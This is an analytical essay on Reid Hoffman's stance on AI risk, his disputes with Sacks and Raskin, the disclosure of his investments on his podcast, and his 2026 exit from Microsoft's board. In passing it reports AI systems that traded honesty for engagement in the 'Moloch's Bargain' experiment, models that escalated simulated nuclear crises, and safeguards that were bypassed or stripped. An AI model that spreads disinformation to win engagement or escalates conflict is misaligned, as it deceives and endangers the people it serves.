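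So the argument works for someone who already thinks the danger from AI is very small, but it cannot persuade anyone who puts it at 10%. Hoffman has said little to support a small figure. When the Associated Press asked him about Hinton's warnings, he said he compares risks with that of driving to the airport and does not worry much about anything of that size (Liedtke, 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*). He added that if the risk were existential, that would be a reason to put more energy into steering. This is a sensible concession, but it leaves open how large he thinks the risk is.

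The argument also gives less support for moving quickly than it seems to. On the same invented figures, and with the risk spread evenly over the century, the other dangers amount to about 0.03% a year, and AI would remove a third of that. A year's delay would therefore add about 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. It would still reduce existential risk overall if the extra year of safety work cut AI's own danger from 1% to, say, 0.98%. People would also die in that year of diseases that AI might have cured, which is a serious but separate harm. Hoffman's best reply is that the delay would not improve safety at all, because only careful developers would stop. He made that case on *Possible* in late 2025, as the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP* records.

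It may also be possible to get the benefits without most of the danger, because a system that designs vaccines need not be an agent that sets its own goals. If developers can build such systems separately, the pandemic argument supports building them but gives little reason to hurry the development of agents that set their own goals.

Iterative deployment needs time for many rounds of release and correction before the most dangerous systems arrive, so the case for it is weaker the sooner they arrive. Hoffman was inconsistent about how near superintelligence was. He told the Associated Press that "some version of superintelligence" already existed, and in the same week told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was "not at all clear" people would ever get there. He may have meant broad knowledge in the first case and general superiority to humans in the second.

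### Andreessen, All-In and the rules Hoffman would accept

Hoffman's optimism has much in common with that of Andreessen, the Meta director. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". Hoffman made much the same point more mildly when he said that the suffering before the release of his medical assistant "is all on us". Both men also reject the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used.

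Andreessen and Hoffman disagree about extinction risk. Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, alongside "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Hoffman treats existential risk as real and as something AI can raise or lower, and he wants companies to have safety teams.

The hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, came somewhere between the two. By 2025 one of them, David Sacks, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In podcast*, a hostile account on the forum LessWrong, describes them attacking almost anyone who worried about AI killing everyone or opposed the administration's AI strategy. It also credits them with repeatedly agreeing that existential risk from AI is real. This is probably accurate, since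 a critic has little reason to invent a point in his opponents' favour.

Hoffman wanted narrow regulation to prevent the worst outcomes, such as terrorists or rogue states using AI, and monitoring for the rest. He told Marketplace that he hoped the government would preserve the safety testing in President Biden's executive order, which Trump had repealed on his first day in office. For other harms, he preferred to set a target and fine companies in proportion to the damage, leaving them to work out how to avoid it. Yet when the Associated Press asked whether he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease up on regulating technology, he answered "I do". The two statements are compatible if he wanted a few strict rules but fewer rules overall, though they could give audiences quite different impressions.

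His account of the seat belt supports more regulation than the phrase "Innovation is Safety" suggests. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that carmakers resisted seat belts and that others had to push until the industry gave way. Engineers' invention of the belt was therefore not enough to put it in every car.

Hoffman was also wary of companies publishing their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter a model, because someone could adapt a model to give advice on making anthrax. That fear is reasonable, but his position also benefits OpenAI and other companies that keep their best models closed. Still, a long-standing commercial bias seems unlikely, because he called himself a "massive open source advocate" and had spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software.

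*The Accelerationists* (2025), part of *The Last Invention*, a podcast series about AI, still grouped Hoffman with the other side. It featured him alongside a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement known online as Beff Jezos, whom Andreessen had named as a patron saint of techno-optimism. Hoffman had accepted the word "accelerationist" himself in 2023. He was a bloomer by his own scheme, but to outsiders the difference between bloomers and zoomers could look small.

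### The quarrel with David Sacks

Sacks saw the difference as large. Hoffman had already criticised Sacks's side in April 2025, when he was asked about Sacks's role in the White House and said that opposition to "woke AI" was "detrimental to American success" (Capelouto, 2025, *Railing against 'woke AI' hurts American success, Reid Hoffman says*).

In October Sacks accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests. Anthropic had backed a California law requiring more transparency from leading AI developers, and had opposed a federal bar on state AI laws. Hoffman replied on X that Anthropic was "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He said that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google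 and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely, while some other laboratories disregarded safety and had bots that "sometimes go full-fascist".

Sacks answered that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Musk endorsed Sacks's answer in one word. Hoffman's list had not included Musk's AI company, and Musk had sued Hoffman the year before. Hoffman said that Sacks had evidently not read the post, and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for a "professional conversation".

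Nolan cites Hoffman as the source for Greylock's investment in Anthropic, so Hoffman did disclose a stake. But he had ties to three of the four companies he praised, and readers who knew only about Anthropic would have underestimated how many. He also sat on Microsoft's board, and his foundation had been among OpenAI's first investors. In a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, the host described him as an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

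In the reply that Nolan quotes, Sacks attacked Hoffman's political spending. He did not address the financial conflict or whether Anthropic was in fact safer than its rivals.

Sacks was poorly placed to raise the conflict of interest. Within weeks, The New York Times published an investigation of his own business interests, and other investors rushed to defend him. Andreessen praised him as a capable citizen who had volunteered for government service, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts*. Another investor argued that America could not lead in AI unless American investors in AI did well. Gizmodo objected that this did not answer the Times's central point about Sacks. The investor's argument was also close to Hoffman's claim in January to speak for society and his industry at once.

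## The Microsoft exit and the renewed dispute over slowing AI, 2026

In November 2025, a month after the quarrel with Sacks, Hoffman and Finger interviewed Aza Raskin, who thought AI companies were moving much too fast. Raskin invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that a page never ends, and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises how technology companies compete for people's attention.

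On 5 February 2026 the Center for Humane Technology republished the conversation on its own podcast. It told listeners that the choice might surprise them, because the center had criticised the "move fast" mentality that Hoffman had championed.

### The conversation with Aza Raskin

Finger asked Raskin about a new open letter calling for a pause in AI development. According to the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, he replied that companies were releasing the most "uncontrollable" technology ever invented, faster than any before it and with every incentive to cut corners on safety. He said that people who argue America must beat China imagine a race towards a weapon they can control, but nobody has shown that they can control it. Finger took this as support for a pause. Raskin said the question was too narrow and that he wanted developers to coordinate so they could build AI differently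 and still get the benefits.

His argument was mainly about incentives. He had created infinite scroll before social media existed, and had learned from its later use that "incentives eat intentions". He expected the same of AI, because a company that declined to exploit its users would lose to one that did. He cited an experiment called Moloch's Bargain, in which AI systems told not to lie competed for likes and sales. As he remembered the results, an 8% gain in engagement came with 188% more disinformation.

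Hoffman put the chance that Raskin was right about the danger "above zero", but called letters calling for a pause "frankly dumb". He said that only developers who care about humanity would heed such a letter, which would leave the technology to people who don't. He included some Americans in that group, as well as China. He also rejected a 60% chance of human extinction, a figure he attributed to Hinton, and said only a massive asteroid heading for Earth would justify a number like that. He supported work on controlling AI better but doubted that control could ever be complete.

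His objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against one that governments impose and inspect. That kind of pause would bind careless developers too, though it would have to cover China. Raskin thought that helping rivals coordinate was the central problem and that hardly anyone was funding work on it. Their disagreement largely depends on whether rivals would agree to coordinate, and neither man offered much evidence on that.

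Hoffman and Raskin did agree on some regulation. Hoffman guessed that chatbots had probably prevented more suicides than they had caused. Raskin answered that only the companies had the data, and that they avoided looking at it because what they found could make them liable. Hoffman said he "1000%" agreed on the need for transparency laws that would require companies to give audited answers to set questions, at least to the government. Both wanted more protection for children. Raskin would strictly limit AI companions that profit from children's engagement, and Hoffman would have companies send reports to parents. Such rules would apply to companies Hoffman had invested in.

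The two men differed in what they disclosed. Raskin volunteered that he and his colleagues had been expert witnesses in lawsuits against OpenAI and another chatbot company over suicides. Hoffman mentioned that he had co-founded Manas AI, a drug discovery company, when he recommended AI for medicine. He did not mention his tie to OpenAI when he said it did not yet have an engagement-based business model. Raskin replied that more users still raise OpenAI's valuation, and Hoffman conceded the "equity value". Hoffman's foundation had been among the first holders of that equity. In its introduction, the Center told listeners that he had been a major early investor in OpenAI, but the notes to the original episode did not mention this.

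The episode is good evidence that Hoffman and Finger were willing to broadcast a serious critic. In the 2023 episode on AI's critics, Hoffman had responded to them without any of them present. But Raskin was a friend whom Hoffman had known for nearly two decades, so the invitation is weaker evidence of how he and Finger would treat a hostile critic.

### Twenty-three episodes from 2026

A single interview cannot show what the programme usually offers. Of the 23 items in Hoffman's feed from 7 January to 5 June 2026, including specials and one episode from another podcast, seven concern a company in which he had a stake or a board seat. An item counts if its notes name Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Manas or one of their products as a subject of discussion, not just in a guest's biography.

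| Date | Subject named in the notes | Hoffman's tie | Do the notes mention the tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | ChatGPT, among tools for individuals | Early investment in OpenAI through his foundation | No |
| 25 February | An update on Manas | Co-founder | He gives the update, but the notes do not call him a founder |
| 15 April | ChatGPT in cars | As for 14 January | No |
| 29 April | ChatGPT's image generator | As for 14 January | No |
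| 13 May | Anthropic's push into finance | Greylock's investment | No |
| 27 May | Manas, and Anthropic's business | Co-founder; Greylock's investment | Manas yes, Anthropic no |
| 5 June | Microsoft's plans for AI, and Manas | Director; co-founder | Manas yes, Microsoft no |

Three of the seven use ChatGPT as one example among several, and leaving them out gives four. The number could also be higher than seven. Hoffman told Raskin that he had lost count of the companies he had invested in, and the guests included the heads of Replit, Notion and Imbue, which all make AI products. The notes do not show whether he had invested in any of the three.

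The notes for the 22 April episode could easily have disclosed more. They list the guest, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, as a former Microsoft board member and a current member of Anthropic's board. They do not mention that Hoffman, who interviewed him, was a Microsoft director whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, though Hoffman may have said so in the recording.

Eleven of the 23 items had a guest, and the notes describe none of them as wanting slower development. The closest is Kanjun Qiu of Imbue, who discussed how to make AI agents trustworthy by design. The notes are short, so a guest may have argued for caution without it being recorded. The hosts themselves discussed some worrying subjects, including Pope Leo's warnings about AI and an experiment in which leading models kept escalating simulated nuclear crises. But they presented these concerns in their own words, so listeners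 seldom, if ever, heard the case for slowing down from someone who believed it during this period.

On 11 February Hoffman argued that people were wrongly blaming AI for layoffs caused by economic turbulence and companies' adjustment after the pandemic. He said much the same in June on *Pioneers of AI*, a podcast that had supplied *Possible* with an episode the month before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, contrasted this with Goldman Sachs estimates that AI was eliminating about 16,000 net American jobs a month in April and 11,000 by June. Those numbers are small in a workforce of well over 150 million, so Hoffman could be right about most layoffs even if the estimates are correct. But young people looking for their first job bore a disproportionate share of the losses.

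### Leaving Microsoft's board on the podcast

The last item in the sample is an hour-long interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, whose main duties include overseeing the chief executive, so he was interviewing a man he was supposed to supervise. The notes omit this, but Hoffman discussed his board seat in the interview and explained why he was giving it up.

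Hoffman had told Microsoft on 2 June that he would not stand for re-election, according to GeekWire (2026). In the episode, released that Friday, he told Nadella that he wanted to return to "founder mode" at Manas, where early progress had encouraged him. He told *Pioneers of AI* that he would rather be a founder than a "governance person", and that the trigger was a set of proposed drug molecules that Manas's own chemists found promising. Microsoft denied in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that his decision was due to any disagreement over its operations, policies or practices. The denial deserves some weight because a false one would mislead investors, but it does not address conflicts of interest.

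Hoffman cited a conflict of interest when he left OpenAI in 2023 but not when he left Microsoft, although he could have. Microsoft had its own AI products and a close partnership with OpenAI, and he had interests in both OpenAI and Anthropic. His enthusiasm for Manas is enough to explain his departure, and nothing in the public accounts contradicts it. Leaving would also end the awkward overlap between his Microsoft role and his other AI interests.

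He stayed on until the end of his term. Bishop's *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026) reported that Microsoft nominated Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, as a new director in October, and that its proxy statement confirmed Hoffman would leave in December. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing about an unrelated shareholder proposal, dates the annual meeting to 8 December.

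### The shareholders who wanted him out

The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative organisation that buys shares to challenge companies' conduct, had been trying to remove Hoffman for years and opposed him at three annual meetings in a row. Its complaints were mostly political. In 2024 it wrote to the board to ask for his resignation or removal, and it circulated the letter to investors in its *Proxy Memorandum*. The following year NLPC (2025) cited poor judgment, "intemperate rhetoric" and ethically questionable political activities.

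NLPC eventually raised an AI conflict as well. Hoffman sat on the board committee that oversaw Microsoft's work on "responsible artificial intelligence", and NLPC pointed out that Greylock had invested in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In November 2025 Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic, which NLPC said made Greylock's stake more valuable. The group also alleged that Microsoft left this conflict out of its next quarterly report, after disclosing Hoffman's other AI conflicts in every report for more than a year.

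The group's politics are a reason to check the allegation, but they don't make it wrong. The allegation is more specific than most criticism of Hoffman because it identifies a transaction, an interest and a document. Whether Microsoft broke a rule would depend on how much of Greylock's gain was Hoffman's and whether he took part in the decision. Even if the omission was lawful, shareholders would have had good reason to want the information.

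They had no chance to act on it, because the quarter ended on 31 December 2025, after the last vote on Hoffman, and he announced his departure before the next one. He won 99.07% of the votes cast in that last vote, according to Microsoft. NLPC's three failed campaigns support Chia's view that shareholders very rarely remove a director.

### What Hoffman kept

Leaving Microsoft's board ended a formal duty, but he kept a financial interest in AI. His main commitment became Manas, which he had founded with the oncologist Siddhartha Mukherjee and Ujjwal Singh. He told *Pioneers of AI* that Manas pitches itself to investors as "an AI drug discovery factory for creating monopolies". He meant patents, which give the inventor of a drug the sole right to sell it for a limited time. On 27 May, nine days before he explained his departure, *Possible* ran an episode titled "AI's hidden 20-year monopoly",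 in which he argued that medicine could be one of the biggest opportunities in AI.

Manas came up in four episodes between mid-December 2025 and early June 2026, and Mukherjee was a guest on the first. Hoffman's involvement is generally clear from the notes, so disclosure is not much of a problem, but a founder describing his own company has a strong incentive to emphasize its promise. In February Hoffman also argued that curing disease depends on regulation as much as on technology. He may well be right, but a drug company like his would profit from lighter rules, so the argument would be more persuasive from someone without that interest.

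In September Hoffman became an advisory partner at Mosaic Ventures, a London firm that invests only in European AI companies. *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner* (Dina, 2026) noted that he had been an investor in Mosaic from the start and that Mosaic owned part of his company, Manas.

He also remained an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic went public on 19 November. In the June interview, he said there was room for both companies to "win incredibly" and called xAI, Musk's competing company, "a complete train wreck". Lichtenberg told readers that Hoffman had a vested interest in each of these positions. Hoffman did not make these remarks on *Possible*, but the notes to the podcast's Anthropic episodes lacked a similarly plain warning.

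In the same interview, Hoffman objected to a government order of 11 June that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after Amazon's chief executive warned of a way around one model's safeguards. He accepted that there might be a real security concern but called the approach "autocratic willy-nilly", because the government gave no principle for penalising Anthropic and not OpenAI. Hoffman had a financial reason to object, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but his view does not need a financial explanation, because many security experts also thought the order disproportionate.

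### "AI for All Americans"

By September the heads of companies Hoffman had backed were calling for slower development. In *AI for All Americans*, an essay of 16 September, Hoffman (2026) wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slowing advances in the most powerful models, placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinating government safety requirements. Altman, he wrote, agreed that developers should pace their work and admit evaluators. Hoffman called Amodei's proposal "a serious attempt" to reconcile safety with technological leadership, and said he applauded both men's ideas.

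He also wrote that there was "genuine existential risk" and that many experts were debating it in good faith. He had never denied the risk outright, though in 2025 he had likened such discussions to science fiction. His tone had changed, and he gave more weight to people who were worried. He noted that researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in protest, and wrote that companies that warn people about their jobs and perhaps their lives "cannot then ask the public to welcome AI on faith".

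He objected mainly that the calls to slow down left out who would benefit. He argued that companies and governments able to agree on safety terms for further development could also agree on how it will improve ordinary people's lives. He proposed a "dual mandate" to bring prosperity to the many and keep America ahead in AI, while keeping Americans safe. This is a better answer on concentrated wealth than his 2025 remark about rich and poor using the same iPhone, because he now treats how the gains are distributed as something people must bargain for.

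His example was data centres, which he wrote had raised electricity costs by 20% in places like New Jersey. He criticised accelerationists who deny the connection, and said that a town should reject a developer who wants a thirty-year tax break, a secrecy agreement and local ratepayers to pay for the power lines. He thought the communities that will live beside a data centre should decide whether it goes ahead, after public negotiations. In an episode of *Possible* nine months earlier, he and Finger had called for urgent construction and, in the words of the episode's notes, set about "dispelling misinformation" about data centres and electricity bills. The two positions are just about compatible, since some claims about bills were surely exaggerated, but he had moved a long way towards the people complaining.

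He rejected both extremes. Extreme accelerationists, in his account, believe that "speed is safety" and offer displaced workers only a promise of later abundance. That slogan resembles "Innovation is Safety", a chapter title in his book, and he had once accepted the accelerationist label. Extreme decelerationists want to stop all development, which he thought would require unrealistic global cooperation and give power to hostile nations.

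Between these two positions, he had allowed for a slower pace. But his objection to Raskin also applies to Amodei's proposal, because a slowdown by responsible companies could leave AI development to careless ones. Government requirements would partly answer this objection by binding every American developer, but they would not bind China, his main argument against a moratorium.

Hoffman's change of position broadly fit his interests. He called a pause foolish in 2023, when it would have hurt OpenAI and Microsoft, and praised the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, when they favoured pacing. A coordinated slowdown might even help the leading companies keep their lead, which is roughly what Sacks had accused Anthropic of wanting. But the pause letter had called for a six-month halt, while Amodei wanted a slower pace with inspectors and rules, which was much closer to the testing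 and reporting Hoffman had supported since 2023. Hoffman may also have listened to Amodei and Altman because they knew the technology, the same reason he invested in their companies.

### The cyber hurricane

On 7 December, the day before Microsoft's meeting, Hoffman sounded less willing to slow down. "Next year is going to be a cyber hurricane," he told a Fortune conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*). He cited October attacks that had overheated supermarket refrigerators across France, which he thought Iran had probably carried out using openly available AI models stripped of their safety limits. France blamed an Iranian unit, and Iran denied it. Hoffman said there was an above-zero chance that people would have to "rewrite the internet" to withstand AI, and that by 2029 things would be "chaotic".

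The forecast was grim for an optimist, but he still argued against slowing down. He said people hope that slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, but it won't. He wanted developers to put more computing power and effort into defence instead of stopping AI work on cybersecurity.

Supporters of a slower pace mostly want time to test systems and prepare for the damage, and few expect perfect prediction. Hoffman had just given a reason for wanting that time when he said that encryption built into chips was the slowest part of the internet to repair, because hardware is "slower and harder to fix" than software. More computing power can help defenders find weaknesses sooner, but they would still have to design, manufacture and install new chips. Delaying the release of the models most useful to attackers would give defenders some of the time to do this.
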